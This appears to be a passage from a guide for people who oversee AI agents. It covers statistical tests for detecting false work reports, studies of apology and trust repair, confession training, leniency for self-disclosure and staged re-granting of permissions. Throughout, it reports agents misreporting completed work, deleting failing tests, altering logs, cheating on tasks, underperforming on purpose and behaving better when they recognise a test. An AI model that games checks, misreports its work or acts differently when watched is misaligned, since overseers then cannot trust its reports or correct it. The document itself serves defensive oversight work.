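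*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system using risk adjusted sequential probability* applied a version of this test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007, with the same 5% and 10% error rates. The aim was to find hospitals where the odds of death were at least twice what the patients' conditions would predict. Across 83 yearly hospital records, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, compared with five at two hospitals in the state's public reports. An overseer could similarly adjust for the difficulty of tasks, so that an agent doesn't look dishonest merely because it does more of the work that all agents tend to misreport.

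The test assumes that false reports are independent, so here too the overseer should count those with a shared cause as one incident.

The test also has to restart after it clears an agent, or earlier true reports can hide a later decline. If the overseer kept adding to the same total, an agent with 100 true reports would need 13 false ones in a row before the test flagged it. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a running score that solves this problem by never falling below zero. Using the figures above, a false report would add 1.10 points and a true one would subtract 0.11, so three false reports in a row would pass the threshold of 2.89 however good the earlier record was. Such a score eventually raises a false alarm about any agent that sometimes misreports, so an overseer who uses it for years should set a higher threshold.

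Whatever these tests show, the overseer should suspend an agent after the first confirmed incident of altering a log or trying to misuse a password, because waiting for a second could be disastrous. The ISO standard similarly has a special provision for critical classes of defect.

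## What an agent's apology, admission or promise is worth

An agent confronted about falsely reporting that it ran tests will often apologise and promise to run them next time. The triggers in the previous section don't depend on that reply, but many overseers will take it into account, because people are used to judging each other partly by how they respond when caught. Experiments on trust repair are a good guide to how an overseer will react to the apology, but they provide little evidence about what the agent will do next.

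### How people respond to each other's apologies

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that her references had accused her of filing a false tax return for a client. The references said either that she hadn't known the tax rules or that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics, with no proof offered either way.

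An apology generally worked better when the candidate was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate misreporting. In the misreporting case, students thought she had more integrity, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility if she denied the accusation than if she apologized. The pattern didn't hold for every measure. For instance, it wasn't significant in ratings of her competence.

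Kim and colleagues explain this by people's tendency to treat one lie as more revealing than one mistake. Admitting a mistake therefore does the candidate little harm and offers some hope that she will improve, while admitting deliberate falsification convinces people that she is dishonest. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, adds in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later repentance. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in *Repairing trust with individuals vs. groups*, and also found that groups are generally harder to win back than individuals. A review committee may therefore stay suspicious of an agent for longer than a single manager would.

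If overseers react like those students, an agent suspected of lying does best to deny it. But the first experiment left the truth unknown. In a second one, evidence of guilt or innocence came out afterwards, and trust recovered better when guilty candidates had apologised and innocent ones had denied the charge. An overseer with good logs can usually find out whether the agent lied, and should do so before considering its apology or denial.

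Participants in *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) experienced the bad behaviour themselves. In each of seven rounds, 262 people could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half the participants received a note before each of the first two rounds promising them $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or nothing.

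In the third round, the promise made participants who hadn't received the false notes 58 percentage points more likely to pass the money, but it added only about 7 points for those who had. The apology alone had no significant effect on either group. By the sixth round, the promise hardly mattered even to participants who had never been deceived, because after three fair returns in a row nearly everyone in that group passed the money with or without it.

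The deception had a longer effect. Among people who got no promise or apology, those who had received the false notes were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong conclusion to project from four rounds between strangers, but the gap was growing because people who hadn't been deceived regained their trust much faster.

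An agent that leaves a job unfinished and says so is like the partner who kept the money without sending a note, while one that falsely reports the job as finished is like the partner who promised $12. The experiment suggests that overseers will forgive the first agent after some good work but stay wary of the second, even if both left the same amount undone.

### How people respond to a machine's apology

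Most experiments on trust repair with machines involve errors. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise, which is closer to deception. The robot played ten rounds of a shooting game against each of 82 people. Before the third round, it promised not to immobilise the player's spaceship, but then immobilised it anyway. It either said it had hit the wrong button or exclaimed, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

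Players soon got a chance to immobilise the robot in return. When it had gloated and then denied everything, 60% did so, compared with 30% when it had gloated and apologised, and 14% when it had claimed a slip and apologised. The difference between the robot that gloated and the one that claimed a slip disappeared in later rounds.

In the questionnaire afterwards, players who had seen the robot gloat agreed more strongly that it had lied to them if it apologised (6.5 on a seven-point scale) than if it denied the act (5.05), even though the denial was a second falsehood about something they had just watched happen. Admitting the broken promise seems to have confirmed that the robot had lied. Sebo and colleagues advise caution about designing robots that exploit this, partly because a denial can backfire once people find out the truth.

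In the best-known study of repeated failures, by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 participants worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises (University of Michigan, *Robot*, 2023). The robot fetched boxes in a simulated warehouse, and the person checked the serial numbers to catch any wrong box it brought (Esterwood, *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2023). After three mistakes, no strategy had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's ability or integrity, and denials did worst.

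Robert compares this to "three strikes and you're out", but the experiment doesn't establish that the third mistake is special, because it measured perceived trustworthiness only once, at the end. In a related study that measured trust after every mistake, the robot's response made a significant difference only after the second mistake. The participants' wariness was also reasonable, since a robot that brings three wrong boxes out of ten isn't reliable, however well it apologises.

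Esterwood also found that after an apology, denial or promise, people saw less integrity in a human-like robot than in a machine-like one that used the same strategy. If this applies to text, an agent that writes warm, remorseful apologies might be trusted less than one that just lists what it got wrong. But a robot's body is very different from a chat window, so this inference is too weak to rely on.

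In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's opinion of a robot's communication recovered strongly after it apologised, but their belief in its competence recovered only partly. Participants who were pessimistic about robots cared most about seeing the mistake corrected. Willingness to give the robot work fell after as few as two errors.

Promises can also make matters worse. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its first failure. An overseer may react the same way to an agent that promises to stop making a false claim and then repeats it. But if the promise was never good evidence of improvement, breaking it is hardly further evidence against the agent.

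| Study | Participants | What went wrong | Error or deception | Effect of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 | An alleged false tax return | Error in one version, deception in the other | Apology better for error, denial better for deception |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | 262 | A partner kept all the money | Deception for half the participants | Promise added 58 points without deception, about 7 after it |
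| Sebo and colleagues | 82 | A robot broke a promise | The robot presented it as a slip or as deliberate | Least retaliation after a claimed slip and an apology |
| Esterwood | 240 | A robot brought three wrong boxes | Error | Nothing fully restored perceived ability or integrity |

### Why restored trust isn't evidence of better behaviour

All these experiments measure how people react. Kox describes a trust violation as any behaviour by an AI agent that reduces a human's trust in it. By that definition, a false report that nobody notices is not a violation, but an honest report of bad news might be. The definition suits a study of human reactions, but an overseer who wants calibrated trust needs to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed. If it hasn't, an apology that restores trust makes the overseer's trust less calibrated.

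A human apology is often evidence that the person will change, because apologising is risky. An employee who admits to padding a report gives the manager grounds for discipline and will look much worse if they do it again. People who don't intend to change are therefore somewhat less likely to apologise sincerely, or at all. Suppose a manager thinks an employee has a 30% chance of improving. If 60% of employees who go on to improve apologise unprompted, and only 30% of the others do, an unprompted apology has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to about 46%.

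Now suppose that an agent apologises 98% of the time when somebody points out an error, whether or not the error will recur. The ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 30%. The agent gives up nothing by apologising, and the next instance won't remember the apology. A detailed apology isn't much better unless the overseer can check the details, because a language model can write a detailed apology as easily as a short one. Unlike "I'm sorry, I should have been more careful", the explanation "the payment tests never ran because the test database was down" gives the overseer something to look up and possibly fix.

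A promise is an agent's prediction about itself, and there is now good evidence that models make such predictions poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They then asked each model how often it would misbehave in each situation. Across 12 model set-ups from six developers, the predictions had almost no relationship to the measured behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04.

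Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35). A model's account of what it would do seems to describe what AI assistants in general do, with a flattering bias. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Leading models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than smaller ones.

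Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past behaviour, which raised the correlation to 0.19. The correlation was 0.28 when a different model read the same record. An overseer who wants to predict what an agent will do should therefore give the agent's audit history to another model, or read it themselves, before asking the agent what it intends.

These were predictions about hypothetical situations. A promise made after a particular mistake might be more reliable, because it works as an instruction while it remains in the agent's context. An agent that has just written "I will run the full test suite before reporting" may well do so for the rest of the session. The overseer can get the same benefit without any show of remorse, and make it last, by putting that sentence in the agent's standing instructions.

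There is very little direct evidence on how often agents repeat a falsehood after apologising for it. Ryan Greenblatt's experience suggests that agents can be candid when questioned and still oversell their work in reports. His agents readily admitted to unfinished work when he asked but kept overselling other work. However, he wasn't tracking apologies.

An overseer could test whether an agent's apology and promise change its behavior. The overseer would choose a task on which the agent often misreports and run it many times in each of three ways: with the earlier apology and promise in the context, with a plain instruction to run the tests, and with neither. If the promise has no more effect than the instruction, the overseer can ignore future promises. A task with a high rate of false reports requires far fewer runs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 60% to 30%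 takes about 42 runs of each kind, while detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes about 360.

### Admissions that carry information

An admission is worth more than an apology when it reveals a problem nobody had found. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to train models to make such admissions. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession. The model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

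In one example, the model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported failing to meet the word counts.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, and reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4%, which it defines as the probability that the model disobeys an instruction and then doesn't confess. Taken literally, that is a share of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so an overseer shouldn't assume that such a model will admit to 95.6% of its false reports. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

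Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model which learns to fool the task grader wouldn't learn to fool the confession grader as well, because telling the truth is easier. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the task grader 50% of the time. Training will favour the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the confession grader 50% of the time. But a model that admits to the trick can point to the line of code that proves it, so the confession grader will probably accept the admission more than 50% of the time, and training will favour honesty.

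An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. A model was trained with a weak grader that was bad at counting words, and the same grader scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and in the end it admitted to nearly every failure.

The method has several weaknesses. Most missed confessions came from models that didn't realise they had done anything wrong, so a confession is least useful for honest errors that an agent can't see. In one test, a score above 50% would supposedly stop the models' deployment, which gave them a reason to do badly on purpose. After confession training, some admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't give the reason. An overseer might then learn that an agent skipped a test but not that it did so deliberately. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may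 answer questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's reasoning text can reveal such problems, and in many of their tests a monitor did better with that text than with the confession.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raises a more basic objection in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*. The commenter accepts that the argument probably holds today, but expects it to fail once models can predict which false statements will go unnoticed. A model could then confess to something trivial and call it the worst thing it had done, and checking that claim would be as hard as checking all the work. I find this convincing for very capable models, and it is a reason for overseers to keep auditing some of the reports that come with a confession.

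*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method that trains a small set of extra weights for honest reporting. These weights stay switched off while the model does its main work, so training them can't change how the model behaves. Confession training alters the weights the model normally uses, which could in theory make it worse at its job. The paper also cites a study in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more willing to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests. Honesty about small things may therefore extend to larger ones, at least when models are trained for it.

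An overseer can ask any agent for a similar list after each report, though an agent without the training will probably give vaguer answers. The list can still be well worth having, even if the agent often fails to admit a problem. Suppose 48 of the agent's 400 monthly reports are false, as the 12% rate implies, and the agent admits a problem in 60% of those but also wrongly admits one in 5% of the true reports. By checking the roughly 47 reports with admissions, the overseer would find 29 false ones, whereas 47 random checks would find about six. Among the reports without an admission, 5.4% would still be false. Those percentages are invented, and the overseer would have to measure the real ones with random audits.

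### How penalties can teach concealment

Suppose the overseer responds to an admitted false report exactly as it would to one it discovered. That seems fair, because the reports are equally false. But an agent that admits a problem is certain to face the response, while one that conceals it will face the response only if an audit catches it. If the overseer audits 50 of 400 reports and each audit catches 90% of false ones, the chance of discovery is only 11%. Concealment is then the cheaper policy unless admitting costs less than 11% of what discovery costs:

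cost of admitting < chance of discovery × cost of discovery

The incentive can matter even if an agent doesn't do this calculation or care about its permissions. Suppose a developer trains on customers' complaints and ratings, and customers complain as much about admitted failures as about discovered ones. Reports that hide failures will then score better on average, and training will strengthen whatever produced them. An overseer can have a similar effect without any training. If it compares two agents by counting known incidents, it may keep the one that hides more of them.

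Confession training avoids the problem by keeping the two rewards separate, but that separation holds only within OpenAI's training. If overseers withdrew permissions because of confessions, and the results were used in later training, that training could penalise the model for confessing. Overseers who report incidents to a developer should therefore mark which ones the agent disclosed itself, and ask the developer not to penalise the disclosure.

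Removing all penalties for admissions has the opposite problem. A model in confession training can cheat, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another for admitting it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. That is tolerable in a research tool but not at work, where an agent could delete a failing test every week and promptly admit it each time.

### What aviation does about admitted mistakes

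Aviation regulators faced the same dilemma with pilots, who often know about dangerous mistakes that nobody else saw. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of what went wrong from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. People are more willing to report to NASA because it isn't the regulator and can't punish anyone.

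Reporting also gives pilots some protection. If the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, learns of a violation by other means, it can still record it, but it will generally waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have been found to have committed another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes aren't covered.

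An agent has no licence to protect, so the waiver can't motivate it as it does a pilot. The scheme is still a useful model because it separates three things that overseers tend to combine: learning about a mistake, recording it, and punishing it. An overseer can punish leniently and still learn about mistakes and record them. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common mistakes are, and the same would be true for agents. If an agent's admissions double, it may be making more mistakes or admitting more of them, and only random audits can show which.

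### A rule for disclosures

A workable rule depends mainly on when the agent disclosed the problem:

| When the agent disclosed it | What to record | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| In the report itself | Unfinished work, but no false report | Finish the work or reassign it |
| Later, before anyone asked or began a check | A false report that the agent corrected | Repair any damage, and don't count it towards removing a permission |
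| Only when someone asked about that problem | A false report | Respond as usual |
| After denying it, or not at all | A false report, possibly a lie | Respond as usual, and check related reports |

If the overseer asks for a list of problems after every report, an admission in that list should count as unprompted, because the request doesn't reveal suspicion. The admission has to be specific enough to check. "Some edge cases may need further testing" shouldn't earn leniency, because an agent could attach it to everything it writes.

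The corrected reports in the second row should still count in full when the overseer estimates how often the agent's reports are false, because someone could have acted on them before the correction arrived. If the estimate rises, the overseer should check more reports. These extra checks respond to the risk and take nothing away from the agent, so they don't penalize honesty. The leniency applies only to the triggers for withdrawing authority, and even there it has a limit. If the agent keeps admitting to the same act, the overseer should make the act impossible, for example by blocking the deletion of tests.

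A partial discount for admission may seem more reasonable than full leniency, but it works only if discovery is likely. Halving the response to an admitted false report makes admission the better policy for the agent only when the overseer would otherwise discover more than half of such reports. An overseer who audits one report in eight would discover far fewer than that. One who runs a good automated checker on every report might discover enough, and could then offer only the partial discount.

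As in aviation, the rule doesn't cover serious misconduct. The overseer should still suspend an agent that admits to altering a log. The admission should make the investigation quicker, and the response shouldn't be harsher than if the overseer had found the alteration without being told.

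## Deciding when to return authority

An overseer who has removed some of an agent's permissions will usually want to restore them, because approvals are slow and someone has to do the work the agent no longer does. Waiting alone doesn't help, since an unchanged agent will probably keep misreporting at the same rate. The overseer should find the cause of the false reports, fix it, test the fix, and then return permissions one at a time, starting with those whose misuse is easiest to undo.

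### Finding the cause and testing a change

Suppose four of the six false completion claims in the worked case came after the software had cut the test output short. The overseer can then use the rerun described earlier as the test, running each of the six tasks ten times with full output. The overseer also needs to run each task ten times with the old set-up, because these tasks were chosen for having gone wrong, and some would have gone right the second time even without the change.

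Running the old set-up twice is worthwhile because it shows how much the results vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Both samples come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. If two batches of 60 old runs contain 24 and 27 false reports and the new batch contains 6, chance probably doesn't explain the drop.

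In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that scored them, so extra runs would help more than a better judge. An overall score also hid changes that affected only some kinds of behaviour. The overseer should therefore compare each kind of task separately, because full test output may fix the problem in bug-fix reports without improving the file reviews.

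Sometimes no cause turns up. The overseer then has only the agent's later record to go on.

### How many clean reports are enough

After the original audit, the overseer's estimate was Beta(7,63), which has a mean of 7 ÷ 70, or 10%. After n more audited reports without a false claim, the mean is 7 ÷ (70 + n), which returns to 5% when n reaches 70. At 50 audits a month, that takes about six weeks. Even then, there would be about a 45% chance that the agent's true rate was above 5%.

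One new false report raises the 7 to 8, so the total has to reach 160 and the overseer needs 90 further audits instead of 70. It takes 19 true reports to offset each false one, so an agent that misreports exactly 5% of the time makes no progress toward the target on average. One that misreports 2% of the time would need about 117 audits. An overseer who is content with an ordinary agent should set the target slightly higher, at 6% for example. An agent that makes no more false reports would reach that after 47 audits, and one with a 5% rate after about 280 on average.

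Overseers who don't want to choose a prior can use the rule of three. If n cases include no bad outcome, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. An agent that misreports at rate p passes n audits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So about 60 clean audits put the upper limit at 5%, and about 300 put it at 1%.

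| New false reports | Audits to bring the estimate back to 5% | Audits to bound the rate below 5%, no prior | Audits to bound the rate below 1%, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 90 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 110 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 130 | 153 | 773 |

The last two columns hold only if the overseer fixes the number of audits beforehand. An overseer who keeps auditing until 60 reports in a row are clean will eventually get that result. An agent with a 5% rate produces such a run after about 410 audits on average, or roughly eight months.

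The new sample also has to include the kind of work that went wrong, even if the overseer stopped assigning it after the first audit.

### After a change of model, prompt or tools

The figure of 70 gives the old record full weight, as if the agent had not changed. After a change of model, prompt or tools, the old reports should count for less, as in the earlier example where each counted as half a report. Statisticians call this a power prior, which here means multiplying the old counts by a weight between 0 and 1. The old data then have an effective sample size of roughly the weight times the original size (*From priors to performance*, 2026).

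Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best weight for a change of known size. For a single rate it is

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × N × D)

where N is the number of old reports and D measures how far the rate has moved. If the rate went from p to q, then

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

If the fix halved the rate from 10% to 5%, D is about 0.021, and the 50 old reports get a weight of about one third. The six false and 44 true reports then count as roughly 2 and 15, which turns the Beta(1,19) prior into Beta(3,34), with a mean of 8.1%. Just 23 more clean reports would lower the mean to 5%. A longer history would barely change this, because 500 old reports would count as about 23, and however many there were, they could never count as more than 24.

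D depends on the new rate, which is what the overseer is trying to find out, so an overseer who assumes a large improvement will find it easier to prove one. The reruns of the six tasks give an independent basis for a guess. The guess can be rough, since Reznik shows that using double the ideal weight reduces accuracy only slightly. Without any such test, it is safer to keep a bad record at full weight. The formula is also an approximation that works best with large samples, so 23 is best read as a few dozen.

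A version number is a poor guide to when an agent has changed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tracked in ChatGPT became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the frequency of the typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of one version than between versions. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of that variation, and an overseer can change its own agent's instructions without thinking of it as an update.

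An overseer who turns down an agent's reasoning after clearing it should audit the agent again. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

### Why honest reports don't settle the risk of serious misconduct

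Seventy clean audits are good evidence that the agent can be trusted with routine reports but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with payments, because a deceiver of the kind Sobel describes would have filed the same 70 reports.

Finding the cause of the six overclaims can do more to lower the estimated probability of serious misconduct. If truncated output would mislead a harmless agent as easily as a dangerous one, the overclaims are no longer evidence for either explanation, and the estimate drops from 2% back to about 1%. That is just below the 1.2% at which unsupervised payments break even in the worked case. Both figures rest on guesses, so the overseer should look for other evidence before relying on such a small margin.

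The most direct evidence comes from realistic, high-stakes tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models, acting as coding assistants at an AI lab, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. For payments, an overseer could use the test with fake credentials described earlier.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Kaplan could also see the effect of harmful training in the model's internal state while its answers still looked normal. Customers of a commercial model usually can't examine its internal activity, so they have to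 rely on the developer.

That makes outside review more valuable. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information. Few customers could negotiate such terms, but any customer can read what the reviewers publish. But a review may end without a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

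### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can't easily anticipate a random audit of finished work, because nothing distinguishes the chosen reports when the agent writes them. A staged test, however, can lose most of its value if the agent recognizes it.

Suppose the probability that an agent is dangerous is 2%, and a dangerous agent would misbehave in half of the tests it mistook for real situations. If no dangerous agent recognised the tests, ten clean results would cut the probability to about one in 50,000. But if 80% of dangerous agents would recognise the tests and behave well throughout, ten clean results would cut it only to 1.6%, and a thousand more tests of the same design would leave it there. A little over 40% of dangerous agents would have to mistake the tests for real situations before the probability fell below the 1.2% break-even point for payments.

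Researchers disagree about how often agents behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed their scores substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. An agent that misunderstands a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

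Newer models give more cause for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a single line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task not designed as a trap, and in some apparently honest solutions it misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

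In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In the reassuring studies, recognising a test often makes little difference to how an agent behaves, but an overseer shouldn't assume this of a recent model. The overseer can repeat peralice's comparison by running their own staged test with and without a line telling the agent that it is a test. If the agent behaves very differently when told, its clean results deserve little weight. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test both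 times.

An agent that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. Heidari and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. For every model, the classifiers could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of the model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed.

### Using ordinary work as test material

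Overseers can make a test look like real work by building it from records of real work. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of runs from standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were close to the real ones on this and two other measures of test recognition.

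An overseer can do the same with last month's tasks by cutting each session just before the work report and having the new configuration write the report. This is harder with agents because their next actions depend on files and outside services that have since changed. For coding sessions, OpenAI had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

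Replays can still mislead when the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2, mostly because of such differences.

Ordinary work also contains few chances to do serious harm. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, and the overseer in the worked case has 400 tasks a month. The overseer should therefore choose past sessions in which something blocked the agent, such as an outage of the payment service, and add fake credentials to the replayed copy. Any such addition could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) reduce that risk in *Improving Evaluation Realism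 with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They draft several versions of each simulated step, ask another copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and continue with the most convincing one.

### Returning permissions one at a time

If the overseer returns two permissions together and false reports increase, it won't know which one to take back. A new permission also puts the agent in situations that its clean record didn't cover. Each step therefore needs its own round of audits, with the preset triggers for withdrawal still in force. In the worked case, the order might be:

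| Step | What the agent regains | What the overseer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bug fixes without a check on every report | An estimated false-report rate back near 5% |
| 2 | Merging minor changes | 50 more random audits that set off no trigger |
| 3 | Merging all its own code | The same, with large jobs in the sample |
| 4 | Payments under a low limit | A limit that the payment system enforces |
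| 5 | Payments without a limit | Clean high-stakes tests that the agent probably didn't recognise |

The overseer can first stop routinely checking average bug fixes, because the checks cost more than they are likely to save. If 5% of reports are false, a $15 check is worthwhile only when the possible loss is above $333, and the average bug fix could lose $250. Random audits should continue, but one false report in them shouldn't bring back routine checks, since it raises the estimated rate only from 5% to 5.7%.

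The second and third steps may be unnecessary. If software already merges any code that passes the tests, the overseer gets most of the benefit without relying on the agent's reports.

The fourth step depends more on the limit than on the agent's record. With losses capped at $100,000, the break-even probability is 12%, so the overseer could allow payments even if its estimate were still 2%. If payments are unlimited, the agent may never produce evidence good enough to justify returning the permission.
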